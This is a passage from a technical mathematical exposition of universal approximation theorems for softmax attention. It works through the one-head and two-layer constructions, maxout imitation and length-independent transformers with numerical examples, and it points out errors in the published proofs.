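| (1, 0) | −0.100 | (0, 1) | 0.001 | 0.0000 |

With $\lambda=100$ the head puts almost all its weight on $(0.5,\,1)$, and the output is close to $(0.5,\,0.5)$. The correct output is $(0.36,\,0.4)$. The error of 0.14 comes from the coarse grid, and a larger $\lambda$ would not reduce it. At $\lambda=10$ the head interpolates between neighbouring centres, and the output is much closer, at $(0.339,\,0.409)$. The proof makes the grid fine enough first and then increases $\lambda$, so it does not rely on this interpolation.

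### Max-affine partitions

A max-affine function is the maximum of finitely many affine functions,

$$\max_j\,(a_j^{\top}z+b_j).$$

The affine functions $a_j^\top x+b_j$ divide the domain into cells, where cell $j$ contains the points at which the $j$-th function is the largest. Hude Liu and colleagues call this division a max-affine partition. In their proof, $a_j=v_j$ and $b_j=-\tfrac12\|v_j\|^2$, so cell $j$ contains the inputs nearest to the centre $v_j$. Two cells overlap only on their common boundary, where their affine functions are equal.

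Other choices of $b_j$ give other partitions. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019), in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, show that cell $j$ always consists of the points for which

$$\|z-a_j\|^2-\big(2b_j+\|a_j\|^2\big)$$

is smallest. Geometers call such a partition a power diagram. With the offsets in the proof the bracket is zero, which leaves the ordinary rule of the nearest centre. A larger $b_j$ enlarges cell $j$ at the expense of its neighbours. In the example, adding 0.1 to the offset of $(0.5,\,0.5)$ would raise its score to 0.5, and the head would pick it instead of $(0.5,\,1)$.

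Layers without attention can also partition their input space this way. Balestriero and colleagues showed that each layer of a network with ReLU, max-pooling or similar activations divides its input space into a power diagram.

### Why ties do no harm

On the boundary between two cells, the softmax splits its weight between the two centres, however large $\lambda$ is. Hude Liu and colleagues exclude a small region around the boundaries in a simpler version of their construction. Their main theorem needs no such exclusion, because centres that tie for the highest score are all close to the input. For example, the centres $(0,\,1)$ and $(0.5,\,1)$ tie with a score of 0.4 for the input $(0.25,\,0.9)$. At $\lambda=100$ the output is close to the average of their stored values, which is $(0.25,\,0.25)$, and the correct output is $(0.225,\,0.25)$.

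The lookup head averages final outputs, and an average of several nearly correct outputs is also nearly correct. The deep construction of Yun and colleagues, by contrast, does not control the output at inputs between grid values.

This gives a worst-case bound. Suppose every input lies within a distance $\rho$ of some centre. As in the argument about prefix length, a centre more than $2\rho$ from the input then has a weight of at most $e^{-3\lambda\rho^2/2}$. If $B$ bounds the size of the target's entries and $\omega(r)$ is the most that $f$ can change between two inputs at most $r$ apart, the error is at most

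$$\omega(2\rho)+2BG\,e^{-3\lambda\rho^2/2}.$$

The first term covers the nearby centres and shrinks as the grid becomes finer. For any fixed grid, a large enough $\lambda$ makes the second term as small as desired.

The published proof follows the same plan but has two problems. It groups the centres by score and then treats the gaps between scores as distances. Its lower bound for $\lambda$ also takes the logarithm of a multiple of $\varepsilon$ instead of a multiple of $1/\varepsilon$, so a stricter tolerance would allow a smaller $\lambda$. The bound above avoids both problems.

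### Storing a different output for each token

In the proof outline, the head stores $f(v_j)$ in its value matrix. This does not work directly in the full proof, because a head uses the same values and the same scores $s_j$ for all $n$ output tokens, so the outputs would be identical.

Hude Liu and colleagues therefore put the target into the scores. For each centre $j$ and each output coordinate $r$, the sequence that enters the attention layer has two columns. One has the $r$-th unit vector as its value, and the other has minus that vector. For output token $i$, their scores are

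$$\lambda s_j+\log\Big(1+\frac{f_{ri}(v_j)}{B}\Big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lambda s_j+\log\Big(1-\frac{f_{ri}(v_j)}{B}\Big).$$

The exponential in the softmax turns the two logarithms into factors that always sum to 2, so the softmax denominator is the same for every output token. The factors differ by $2f_{ri}(v_j)/B$, so subtracting one column's weight from the other's gives the stored number up to a constant multiple.

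With $B=2$ in the example, the factors are 1.25 and 0.75, because the nearest centre stores 0.5 for the first output token. If we ignore the other centres, the two columns receive weights of 0.625 and 0.375. Their difference is 0.25, and the final multiplication by $dB=2$ gives 0.5. The published proof sets $B$ equal to the largest absolute value of the target, which is 1 here. The second score at the centre $(1,\,1)$ would then contain the logarithm of zero, which any larger $B$ avoids.

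### The added layer can be any affine map

The sum of linear transformations can compute every affine function of the flattened sequence $z$. To see this, let $E_{ab}$ be a matrix with a 1 in row $a$ and column $b$ and zeros elsewhere. Then

$$E_{ak}\,X\,(c\,E_{lb})=c\,X_{kl}\,E_{ab}.$$

This term multiplies one entry of the input, $X_{kl}$, by $c$ and places the result in row $a$ and column $b$ of the output. A sum of such terms can make each output entry any linear combination of the input entries, and $R$ can add any constant to each output entry. Each product $P_iXQ_i$ is linear in $X$, so the layer can compute only affine functions of $X$.

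A token-wise affine map $x\mapsto Ax+b$ is the special case with one term, in which $Q_1$ is the identity and all columns of $R$ are equal to $b$. The general layer can do four things that a token-wise map cannot:

1. It mixes tokens. With two tokens and $Q_1=(1,1)^{\top}$, the product $XQ_1$ is their sum.
2. It distinguishes positions. With $Q_1=(1,0)^{\top}$, it returns the first token and drops the second. The matrix $R$ can also add a different vector at each position, exactly as the positional encoding $E$ of Yun and colleagues does.
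3. It can copy a token to any number of positions, each time with a different factor.
4. It can add constant columns, which are the same for every input. A constant token is already enough to remove the affine obstacle described in the previous section.

The layer also works only on sequences of length $n$. Each $Q_i$ has $n$ rows, one for each token, so $XQ_i$ is undefined for any other length.

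In the proof, the added layer outputs a matrix with $2dG$ columns. The first row contains the inner products $v_j^{\top}z$, and the rows below form an identity matrix that labels the columns. The two tokens of the example become 18 columns of 19 numbers each. The earlier example, with three two-dimensional tokens and a grid width of 0.1, would need four million columns.

The attention layer differs from the standard one too. In the block formula of Yun and colleagues, $W_O$ multiplies from the left and acts on the coordinates of each token. Hude Liu and colleagues multiply by $W_O$ from the right:

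$$\mathrm{Attn}(Z)=W_VZ\,\mathrm{softmax}\big[(W_KZ)^{\top}W_QZ\big]W_O.$$

The paper's $W_O$ therefore acts on positions. In the proof, it keeps the first $n$ columns of the result, multiplies them by $dB$, and discards the rest. The layer has no skip connection.

### Linear map, softmax, linear map

Only the first row of the added layer's output depends on the input. In the full proof, both $W_Q$ and $W_V$ give this row the weight zero, so the queries and values are constants. The input enters through the keys alone, and every score that affects the output is an affine function of $z$. Output token $i$ is therefore

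$$M\,\mathrm{softmax}(Az+c_i),$$

where the matrices $A$ and $M$ and the vector $c_i$ do not depend on the input. The matrix $A$ contains the centres multiplied by $\lambda$, the vectors $c_i$ contain the offsets and the logarithms, and $M$ combines the values with the factor $dB$.

The whole construction is thus an affine map followed by a softmax and a linear map. It is like the one-hidden-layer network in Cybenko's theorem, applied to the flattened sequence, but with a softmax over all hidden units instead of the sigmoid. Unlike in ordinary attention, the scores contain no products of numbers from different tokens, and no input token attends to another.

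When $n=1$, an ordinary attention layer is linear, but the network in Theorem 4.1 can, for instance, square a number. Its added layer turns the single token into $2dG$ columns, and the softmax runs over those columns.

*A Universal Approximation Theorem for Mixture of Experts Models* (Nguyen, Lloyd-Jones and McLachlan, 2016) proved much earlier that networks of this form are universal. It studied models that combine several simple predictors, called experts, using softmax weights whose scores are affine functions of the input. These models can approximate every continuous function on a compact set in worst-case error, even if each expert's prediction is a constant. The model's prediction is then the lookup formula for one output number, $\sum_j\gamma_jw_j(x)$, where $\gamma_j$ is the constant of expert $j$.

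Their proof uses the Stone–Weierstrass theorem instead of a grid. The theorem applies to a set of continuous functions that contains the constants and all multiples, sums and products of its members, and that has, for any two points, a function taking different values at them. The least obvious requirement is that the set contains products. It holds because multiplying two exponentials adds their exponents, so the product of a softmax average over $g$ experts and one over $m$ experts is a softmax average over $gm$ experts, again with affine scores. This argument doesn't give the number of experts needed for a given accuracy. Hude Liu and colleagues give explicit values for the centres and scale, and show how to fit the formula into the matrices of an attention head.

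### One head without copied tokens

The theorem fails if the added layer can only transform each token separately, add positional vectors and append constant tokens. Consider a standard attention head after such a layer. Let the tokens be single numbers between 0 and 1, and fix all of them except the second, $x_2=t$.

The query at the first position is then fixed. The second token's score for it is an affine function of $t$, and so is the second token's value. All other scores and values are constant, including those of the constant tokens. The first output is therefore

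$$\frac{e^{at+b}(\alpha t+\beta)+N}{e^{at+b}+D},\qquad D>0,$$

for some constants $a$, $b$, $\alpha$, $\beta$, $N$ and $D$. A skip connection only changes $\beta$ and $N$. The derivative of the numerator is $e^{at+b}$ times an affine function of $t$, so it has at most one zero unless the numerator is constant. The output can therefore change sign at most twice as $t$ varies.

Let the target for the first output be $\cos(3\pi x_2)$. Its values at $t=0,\tfrac13,\tfrac23$ and $1$ are 1, −1, 1 and −1, so it changes sign three times. The network has an error of at least 1 at one of these four points, however many constant tokens it has.

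The average error cannot vanish either. The target has constant sign on each of four intervals of $t$, and the output has the wrong sign or is zero throughout at least one of them. For $p=1$, this interval alone adds at least $1/(3\pi)\approx0.106$ to the error. The same holds for every choice of the other tokens.

The lookup head avoids this limit because the added layer copies $t$ into every column, multiplied by a different number for each centre. The softmax then compares as many different functions of $t$ as the target requires. The construction needs this copying because positional information and constant tokens are not enough for a single standard head.

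### In what sense attention is enough

Hude Liu and colleagues present the theorem as a result about "softmax-based attention alone". They argue that earlier proofs relied on feed-forward networks, several heads or special assumptions, which made it hard to isolate the role of attention. They write that their network has no positional encodings, feed-forward networks or extra heads.

Taken literally, this is correct. The network has one head, the softmax is its only nonlinear operation, and no separate component adds positional vectors. But the added layer treats every position differently, so it supplies the information that a positional encoding would. It also combines the tokens, which attention does in a standard transformer, so the attention layer here only provides the nonlinearity.

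The theorem therefore shows that the softmax of one head is nonlinear enough for universality once an affine map has given it access to the whole sequence. By the theorem of Leshno and colleagues, an affine map, a ReLU and another affine map on the flattened sequence are also universal, so the softmax has no special status when such maps are available. The one-head theorem provides no evidence that attention between tokens is sufficient, because its construction does not use any. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* proves a related result for two attention layers. That result also includes linear transformations, so the same question about attention between tokens arises there.

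### Two input sequences

Cross-attention takes its queries from one sequence and its keys and values from another. The original transformer for translation uses it to let the output text attend to the source text. Hude Liu and colleagues state in Theorem 4.2 that if each sequence first passes through its own sum of linear transformations, one head of cross-attention can approximate every continuous function $f(X_K,X_Q)$ of the two sequences in worst-case error. They describe this as the first universality theorem for cross-attention.

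The proof looks up a pair of centres, $v_i$ for the first sequence and $v_j$ for the second. Apart from the logarithms that store the target, the score of the pair is

$$\lambda\Big(v_i^{\top}z_K-\tfrac12\|v_i\|^2+v_j^{\top}z_Q-\tfrac12\|v_j\|^2\Big),$$

where $z_K$ and $z_Q$ are the flattened sequences. With $G$ centres for each sequence, the table has $G^2$ entries, or 81 if both use the nine centres of the example. The queries do depend on the input this time, since they contain the inner products $v_j^{\top}z_Q$. But the keys multiply these by constants, so the score is a sum of two affine functions and never multiplies one sequence by the other. The construction is again an affine map, a softmax and a linear map.

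Both theorems have corollaries for average error that allow discontinuous targets. Their proofs use Lusin's theorem, by which a measurable function agrees with a continuous one outside a set of arbitrarily small measure. Hude Liu and colleagues state the corollaries for all integrable functions and all $p$, which is too general. For example, $1/\sqrt x$ is integrable between 0 and 1, but its square is not, so every bounded function has infinite average error in approximating it when $p=2$. The corollaries hold if the $p$-th power of the target's absolute value is integrable.

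### The number of parameters

The grid need not fill the whole cube. Suppose that $f$ changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two inputs, and that $N_x$ balls of radius $\varepsilon/(3L)$ cover the inputs of interest. The construction in Theorem 5.1 uses one centre in each ball and achieves a worst-case error of $\varepsilon$ with $O(dnN_x)$ trainable parameters. By the bound from the section on ties, centres within $2\varepsilon/(3L)$ of the input contribute an error of at most $2\varepsilon/3$, and the others contribute less than $\varepsilon/3$ when $\lambda$ is large enough.

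This is more useful when the data is low-dimensional. Covering a full cube of dimension $dn$ requires $N_x$ to grow like $(L/\varepsilon)^{dn}$. If the inputs lie on a smooth $m$-dimensional surface, $N_x$ only has to grow like $(L/\varepsilon)^m$.

The count includes only parameters that depend on the target or its domain and leaves out fixed zeros and ones. The terms listed in the proof add up to $3dnN_x+2dN_x+n$, which is 74 for the nine centres of the example. The matrix $R$ alone has another 342 entries, all 0 or 1. In general, $R$ has about $4d^2N_x^2$ entries, so a network that stored and trained its matrices in full would have far more parameters than the bound.

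### The experiments

Hude Liu and colleagues tested one prediction of their interpretation. A sharp partition requires a large $\lambda$, which is part of the query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$. They reasoned that noisy data make a sharp partition harder to form, so training should produce matrices with smaller norms. They trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), with noise levels from 0 to 0.72 in steps of 0.03. On all three datasets, the norms of $W_K$ and $W_Q$ fell as the noise increased.

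This is weak evidence for the partition mechanism, because noise also shrinks weights in much simpler models. In linear regression with one input of variance 1, adding independent noise with standard deviation 0.72 to the input reduces the fitted slope by about a third, even though the model has no attention or partition. The networks also had a feed-forward part after the attention head, which the theorem doesn't require and which could do much of the classification. It is also unclear what the noise affected, because the description mentions Gaussian noise in the data in one place and label noise in another.

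In a smaller, more direct test of the mechanism, Hude Liu and colleagues trained a single head to approximate a step function of one variable and read off the max-affine function from the head's query and key weights. The boundaries between the max-affine function's cells lay close to the target's jumps. Training can therefore find a suitable partition in one dimension, where a few cells are enough.

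## Two attention layers that imitate a ReLU network

In April 2025, the month of the one-head theorem, three of the same researchers and two others published a second universality theorem. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention*, by Jerry Yao-Chieh Hu and colleagues, came out in a revised version in December 2025 and appeared at the conference ICML in 2026. It shows that for every continuous function $f$ from a compact set of $d\times n$ matrices to $d\times n$ matrices, some network

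$$\mathrm{Attn}^{(2)}\circ A_2\circ\mathrm{Attn}^{(1)}\circ A_1$$

comes as close to $f$ as desired in average error. Both attention layers have several heads, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are affine maps on the whole sequence. A plain softmax followed by a linear map can take the place of the second attention layer, and a separate theorem covers worst-case error.

The proof of the one-head theorem stores values of the target function. The new proof instead shows that an attention head can imitate the activation function of a feed-forward network, then uses this to reproduce a ReLU network already known to be universal.

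### Choosing among anchors

The activation function in question is the truncated linear function

$$\mathrm{Range}_{[a,b]}(v)=\min\{\max\{v,a\},\,b\},$$

which returns $v$ between $a$ and $b$ and stays constant outside. With $a=0$ and a large $b$, it equals ReLU on any bounded set of inputs. The head has to apply this function to $v=w^{\top}x+t$, where $x$ is a token, $w$ a weight vector and $t$ a bias.

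Hu and colleagues place $p$ evenly spaced anchors $L_k=a+k(b-a)/p$ in $[a,b]$, for $k=0,\dots,p-1$. The head attends to $p$ columns, where column $k$ has the value $L_k$. If the softmax gives almost all its weight to the anchor nearest $v$, the output is close to $\mathrm{Range}_{[a,b]}(v)$.

As in the one-head lookup, the score leaves out the part of the squared distance $(v-L_k)^2$ that is the same for every option. What remains, up to a constant factor, is

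$$s_k=k\,(L_0+L_k-2v)=\frac{(v-L_k)^2-(v-L_0)^2}{(b-a)/p}.$$

This is linear in $v$. The dot product of a query containing $x$ and 1 with a key containing $-2kw$ and $k(L_0+L_k-2t)$ is exactly $s_k$. The head multiplies $s_k$ by $-\lambda$ for some large $\lambda$, so the smallest $s_k$ gets the most weight.

Take the interval from 0 to 1, ten anchors and $v=0.37$:

| Anchor | $s_k$ | Weight, $\lambda=10$ | Weight, $\lambda=100$ |
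|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.08 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| 0.3 | −1.32 | 0.346 | 0.018 |
| 0.4 | −1.36 | 0.516 | 0.982 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | 0.104 | 0.000 |
| 0.6 | −0.84 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

The minimum is at the anchor 0.4. With $\lambda=100$ the output is 0.398, and it approaches 0.4 as $\lambda$ grows.

The theorem bounds the error by a sum of two terms:

$$\max\{|a|,|b|\}\,\varepsilon_0+\frac{b-a}{p}.$$

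The softmax error comes from weight on the wrong anchors and vanishes as $\lambda$ grows. The interpolation error remains however steep the softmax is. The nearest anchor is at most half a step from the correct output, except near the top of the interval, where the last anchor is 0.9 and the correct output can be as much as a full step away, at 1.

Adding the two errors overestimates the total error. At $\lambda=10$ the output is 0.370, because the weight on 0.3 offsets the weight on 0.4 and 0.5. Ties are harmless for a similar reason. When $v=0.35$, which is equally far from 0.3 and 0.4, the head averages the two and correctly outputs 0.35.

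Hu and colleagues describe the precision of a single head as $O(1/n)$ because they require $p>n$. But the rate depends on $p$, which the linear map can make as large as desired at any sequence length.

### What the linear map supplies

The map $A$ applied before this head turns $n$ tokens of length $d$ into $p$ columns. Most of what it adds does not depend on the input.

| What $A$ supplies | Use in the head | Usual source in a transformer |
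|---|---|---|
| A separate rescaling and shift of the token at each position | Each position has its own weights $w_i$ and bias $t_i$ | Positional encoding and feed-forward layer |
| Multiples $kw$ and matching offsets | Keys of the anchors | Constant tokens or a prefix |
| The anchors $L_k$ | Values, which tabulate the activation function | Activation in the feed-forward layer |
| $p-n$ extra columns | Room for more anchors than tokens | Constant tokens or a prefix |

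Here a linear map is enough to give each position its own affine function, because the map acts differently on each position. A token-wise layer with shared weights could do this only if it were nonlinear and a positional encoding had already separated the tokens.

Only the queries depend on the input, since the keys and values are the same for every sequence. The softmax output for token $i$ therefore depends on $x_i$ alone, and the head acts as a token-wise activation function. The mixing between tokens takes place in the output matrix $W_O$, which acts on positions as in the one-head theorem. If one of its columns contains the numbers $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_n$, the layer writes

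$$\sum_{i=1}^n\eta_i\,\mathrm{Range}_{[a,b]}(w_i^{\top}x_i+t_i)$$

into one position. The $\eta_i$ are fixed weights, so the tokens mix in the same way for every input.

In a variant, the input includes the weights $w$ and biases $t_i$, and $A$ builds the keys from them. Hu and colleagues use this variant to show that an attention layer with skip connections can perform one step of gradient descent on examples in its input. They do not prove universality for this setting.

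### Trading heads for anchors

With several heads, the extra columns become unnecessary. Each head uses the $n$ existing positions as slots, $n-2$ of them for anchors and one at each end for a column with value 0. With $H$ heads there are $p=H(n-2)$ anchors in total, so the interpolation error is

$$\frac{b-a}{(n-2)H}=O\Big(\frac{1}{nH}\Big).$$

Suppose the sequence has seven tokens and the layer has two heads. The first head holds the anchors from 0 to 0.4, with end columns at −0.1 and 0.5. The second holds the anchors from 0.5 to 0.9, with end columns at 0.4 and 1. For $v=0.37$, the first head returns 0.4, while the second selects its lower end column and returns 0. For $v=0.45$, each head has a tie, so the first averages 0.4 and 0, the second averages 0 and 0.5, and their outputs add up to $0.2+0.25=0.45$.

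The published construction fails outside the interval. For $v=1.2$, the second head selects its upper end column and returns 0, but the correct output is 1. Storing $b$ in the last head's upper end column and $a$ in the first head's lower end column fixes this.

In this version, the linear map only appends a one-hot vector marking each token's position, which is an ordinary absolute positional encoding. The heads' weight matrices now contain the anchors. For sequences of at least three tokens, position labels and enough heads can therefore replace a token-wise activation function.

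### From bumps to stored values

For the average-error theorem, Hu and colleagues divide the range of each input entry into $g$ equal intervals, which gives $G=g^{dn}$ cells. The first attention layer determines which cell contains the input, and the second returns the target's value at the centre of that cell.

To test whether an entry lies in an interval, the network adds two ramps. One rises from 0 to 1 at the lower edge, and the other falls from 1 to 0 at the upper edge. Their sum is 2 inside the interval and 1 outside, apart from short stretches at the edges. Adding these sums over all $dn$ entries gives each cell a score, called a bump function. The cell that contains the input scores $2dn$, and every other cell scores at most $2dn-1$.

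Each ramp is a truncated linear function between 0 and 1, so one head can apply a ramp to every token in a given row of the input. $W_O$ then adds up the results. Each cell needs two heads per row, so the whole layer needs $2dG$ heads.

The map $A_2$ then places the stored values $f(v_j)$ below the scores, where $v_j$ is the centre of cell $j$. In the second attention layer, the score $R_j$ of cell $j$ is both its key and its query, so column $j$ gives column $k$ the attention score $\lambda R_jR_k$. All the $R_j$ are positive, so every column attends most to the cell with the highest score. The target consists of $dn$ scalar functions, one for each output entry. Each function has its own head, which uses the corresponding row of stored values and places the result in that function's output entry.

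Suppose the input has two tokens of one number each, the target is $f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1x_2,\,x_1)$ from the previous section, and the range from 0 to 1 is divided into five intervals. This gives 25 cells, with centres at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in each direction. On the input $(0.32,\,0.88)$, the cell around $(0.3,\,0.9)$ scores 4, the eight cells that match the input in only one entry score 3, and the other sixteen score 2. The output is $(0.27,\,0.3)$, and the correct value is $(0.2816,\,0.32)$. The first layer has 50 heads and the second has two.

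The published proof makes three easily corrected errors at this stage. It leaves out the offset that places the ramps at the edges of the interval, gives all heads the same linear map although they need different ones, and sums the selected value over all $G$ columns instead of averaging it.

Unlike the one-head lookup, this network can make large errors on the boundary between two cells. If $x_1=0.2$, both ramps for the neighbouring intervals are at their lower ends, and every interval gives the first entry the same score. The five cells that match the input's second entry then tie, including those centred at $x_1=0.7$ and $x_1=0.9$. The second output is close to the average of the five stored values, 0.5, instead of 0.2. The set of such inputs can be made as small as desired, so the average error is unaffected.

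For three two-dimensional tokens and intervals of width 0.1, the first layer needs four million heads, the same as the number of columns in the one-head construction. Most of these heads duplicate computations, because a ramp depends on only one input entry and one interval. With six entries, ten intervals and two kinds of ramp, there are 120 different ramps. Forty heads could compute them all, three per head, if $A_2$ then combined them into the million cell scores.

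The first attention layer is unnecessary when the linear maps can combine all tokens. The second layer only needs the right cell to have the highest score, which the affine scores of the one-head theorem already guarantee. The version with one attention layer followed by a softmax therefore has one more nonlinear layer than it needs.

### Worst-case error

In the proof of the worst-case theorem, the first layer uses an interval $[a,b]$ so wide that the truncation never takes effect. Each head therefore computes an affine function of each token, and $W_O$ adds these up to an affine function of the whole sequence. The second layer truncates the result at zero, which gives a ReLU, and sums over the hidden units. Together the layers copy a one-hidden-layer ReLU network on the flattened sequence, and such networks are universal approximators by the theorem of Leshno and colleagues.

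The first layer uses one head per hidden unit to approximate a linear function, which an affine map on the whole sequence could compute exactly.

Hu and colleagues require $p$ to grow at least like $n^{5/2}$, but their error bound also contains the size of the query and key matrices. More anchors require a steeper softmax and therefore larger matrices, so the bound does not shrink as it should when $p$ grows. A simpler argument works because the second layer is within a small error of the ReLU at every input in its range, and a ReLU never enlarges an error in its input. The total error is therefore at most the sum of the two layers' errors, weighted by the output weights.

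### The experiments

Hu and colleagues tested the predicted rates by training a single attention layer on truncated linear functions. They used 1,000 sequences of 50 tokens, each token containing ten numbers drawn uniformly between −5 and 5. The target function at each position had its own random weights and bias, which stayed fixed within a run. Averaged over ten runs of 50 epochs, the mean squared error on held-out sequences fell roughly as $1/p$ and $1/H$ and grew linearly with $b-a$.

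Hu and colleagues take this as confirmation of the theory, but the theorem bounds the error itself, not its square. A squared error proportional to $1/p$ means a typical error proportional to $1/\sqrt p$, which shrinks more slowly than the construction's error. The result therefore does not confirm the theorem's rate, though it is consistent with the theorem because training may not find the best weights.

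The task also hardly tests the interpolation. With these inputs and weights, $w_i^{\top}x_i+t_i$ is typically about 9 in magnitude, so for an interval of length 1 around zero, only about 5 percent of the targets lie strictly between $a$ and $b$. For the rest, the layer only has to select the correct endpoint.

A second set of plots shows the attention weights for sequences of 30 tokens and intervals of length 0.5, 1.5 and 3. With the shortest interval, most of the attention went to the first and last anchors, and it spread to the anchors in between as the interval widened. Hu and colleagues had written the anchors into the keys and values by hand, so the plots show that a trained layer can use anchors but don't show that training discovers them.

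For the full two-layer network, they generated 50,000 sequences of five-dimensional tokens. The target was a ReLU network with ten hidden units applied to the flattened sequence, so every output token depended on the whole input. All weights started from random values, and training lasted three epochs. The squared error again fell roughly like $1/p$ and $1/H$. The experiment varied only $p$ and $H$, so it does not show how much of the fit came from attention and how much from the linear maps, which can fit the linear part of the target without attention.

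### Was this the first theorem about attention?

Petrov and colleagues proved universality for a single attention head with a learned prefix, for functions of one vector on a sphere. Hu and colleagues' paper came a year later, though they call it, to the best of their knowledge, "the first work on universal approximation of the attention mechanism".

Hu and colleagues cite Petrov and colleagues' paper among those with "strong assumptions on data or architecture". Petrov and colleagues do restrict the data to the sphere, and they use feed-forward layers for whole sequences. But their attention head requires only extra tokens in front of the input, whereas the two-layer theorem requires maps that treat every position differently. Hu and colleagues' claim to be first can therefore apply only to functions of whole sequences.

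Even there, the claim needs qualification, because applying Huben and Morris's 2023 conversion to the deep network of Yun and colleagues already gives a universal network without feed-forward layers, although that network has far more than two layers and needs a constant token.

The December 2025 abstract of *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* states that two-layer attention "alone" suffices. The ICML abstract leaves out that word. Both mention the linear transformations in their first sentence.

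### Attention as a maximum

Gu, Yang and Zhou also imitate feed-forward networks in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (March 2026), but keep the transformer's own feed-forward layers. They start from maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several affine functions. A unit's rank is the number of these functions. A ReLU unit has rank 2 because it outputs the larger of an affine function and zero.

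Three transformer blocks with hardmax reproduce a layer of such units exactly on any compact set. For example, with the unit $\max(0,\,x_2-x_1)$ and the tokens $(0.4,\,0.9)$, the positional encoding shifts each token into its own interval and labels its position, and the network appends a constant token. A feed-forward layer then applies a piecewise linear function that undoes the shift on each interval and also flips the sign on the first. The two tokens now carry −0.4 and 0.9.

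An attention head adds these numbers at one chosen token. That token attends equally to both input tokens, and the head multiplies the average by 2 to get the sum, 0.5. All other tokens attend to the constant token, whose value is 0. Each affine function has its own head and ends up at a different token, so one round can handle rank at most $n$. Units of higher rank need several rounds.

Another attention layer takes the maximum. Its scores are the affine functions multiplied by $\lambda$, and its values are the same functions without the factor. In the example the options are 0 and 0.5. With $\lambda=20$ the larger one gets weight 0.99995, and the output is 0.49998. For $n$ numbers, the softmax average falls short of the maximum by at most

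$$\frac{n}{e\lambda}.$$

Ties do no harm because tied options have equal values, so the result holds for worst-case error.

With only the options 0 and $t$, the head returns $t\,\sigma(\lambda t)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This is Huben and Morris's approximation to ReLU, and its error is below 0.01 at $\lambda=28$. The anchor construction needs about 100 anchors to guarantee the same accuracy on an interval of length 1, because an anchor head's values are fixed numbers and it can return only averages of them, whereas this head can return $t$ itself.

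The second attention layer implements maximum operations, as Gu, Yang and Zhou conclude about self-attention, but the first only adds. They also conclude that feed-forward layers implement token-wise affine maps, but the feed-forward layer must also be nonlinear across its whole range, because the same weights must act differently on each position's interval. In the theorem of Hu and colleagues, the linear map treats the positions differently, so their network can omit the feed-forward layers.

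Stacking the construction imitates deep ReLU networks. Imitating a network with $D$ layers takes $3D+1$ blocks, and the number of nonzero weights is of the same order as in the original network. The outputs of one maxout layer may overlap, so each layer adds new shifts to separate the tokens again. Since ReLU networks are universal in worst-case error, these transformers are too.

Maxout networks can also represent every continuous piecewise linear function. For a function with $N$ linear pieces, the general theorem uses

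$$3\left\lceil\frac{N^{2dn+1}-1}{n-1}\right\rceil$$

blocks. For two tokens of one number each, the function $|x_1-x_2|$ has two pieces, and the formula gives 93 blocks. Three are enough, since $|x_1-x_2|=\max(x_1-x_2,\,x_2-x_1)$. The formula is so large because the proof writes an arbitrary piecewise linear function as the difference of two convex ones, which may have many more pieces.

The number of linear pieces grows quickly with depth. For sequences of four numbers, 12 blocks of a fixed width can approximate functions with at least 7.9 million linear pieces, and every three additional blocks multiply this lower bound by 49.

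Gu, Yang and Zhou leave open whether attention without feed-forward layers can imitate ordinary networks efficiently. Their construction already contains a constant token and position labels, which Huben and Morris's heads need. Those heads could therefore replace the hidden units in the construction's feed-forward layers one for one, with a small approximation error.

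## One set of weights for every sequence length

The theorems about whole sequences so far fix the length $n$ before choosing the network, so the weights may change with the length. In the deep construction of Yun and colleagues, the number of layers grows with $n$, and the linear maps in the one-head theorem are defined only for length $n$. A language model, by contrast, applies the same weights to ten tokens and to ten thousand. Padding shorter sequences to a maximum length $N$ gives one network for all lengths up to $N$, but that network grows with $N$.

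Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2024), in *Transformers are Universal In-context Learners*, proved a universality theorem in which one network works for every sequence length. Their September 2026 paper on causal transformers does the same for sequences in which order matters.

### The context as a distribution

A softmax head without a mask or positional encoding returns a ratio of two sums over the tokens. Repeating every token once doubles both sums and leaves the ratio unchanged. More generally, the head's output at a given token depends only on the proportion of each value in the sequence, so it is the same at the token 0 in $(0,1)$ and in $(0,0,1,1)$. The same holds for any stack of such heads and feed-forward layers.

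For this reason, Furuya and colleagues represent the context by a probability distribution $\mu$ that gives each of the $n$ tokens the mass $1/n$. An attention layer becomes

$$\Gamma(\mu,x)=x+\sum_{h}W_h\,\frac{\int e^{(Q_hx)^{\top}K_hy}\,V_hy\,d\mu(y)}{\int e^{(Q_hx)^{\top}K_hy}\,d\mu(y)},$$

where $x$ is the token that attends and $y$ runs over the context. The length does not appear in this formula, which also makes sense for a continuous distribution, the limit of infinitely many tokens.

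The target is a function $\Lambda(\mu,x)$, the output required at token $x$ when the context has token distribution $\mu$. This form excludes some simple functions, such as the sum of the tokens, which is 1 for $(0,1)$ and 2 for $(0,0,1,1)$ even though both sequences have the same distribution. It allows the average, which depends only on the distribution.

The theorem also requires $\Lambda$ to be continuous, which needs a distance between contexts of different lengths. This is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Replacing one token out of $n$ moves a mass of only $1/n$. If $\Lambda$ is continuous, the influence of any single context token on its output must therefore vanish as the context grows.

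The maximum fails this test because a context of $n-1$ zeros and a single 1 lies at distance $1/n$ from a context of all zeros, but its maximum is 1 instead of 0. At a fixed length, a steep head can approximate the maximum. With the factor $\lambda=10$, it gives the single 1 a weight of 0.9996 among ten tokens but 0.02 among a million, so $\lambda$ would have to grow with $n$. *On Transferring Transferability* (2025) likewise treats the transfer of a network between input sizes as a question of continuity, for sets, graphs and point clouds.

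### Attention outputs as building blocks

Theorem 1 of the 2024 paper covers every continuous $\Lambda$ on a compact set of tokens. For every $\varepsilon>0$, a single transformer approximates $\Lambda$ to within $\varepsilon$ for all tokens $x$ and all distributions $\mu$, and therefore for sequences of every length. If inputs have $d$ coordinates and outputs have $d'$, the transformer's tokens have at most $d+3d'$ coordinates, and each attention layer has at most $d'$ heads of size 1. The number of layers and the size of the feed-forward networks between them depend on $\varepsilon$, and the theorem gives no explicit bound on either.

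The proof first shows that attention can tell any two distributions apart. For a direction $a$ and a number $c$, one head can compute the softmax-weighted average

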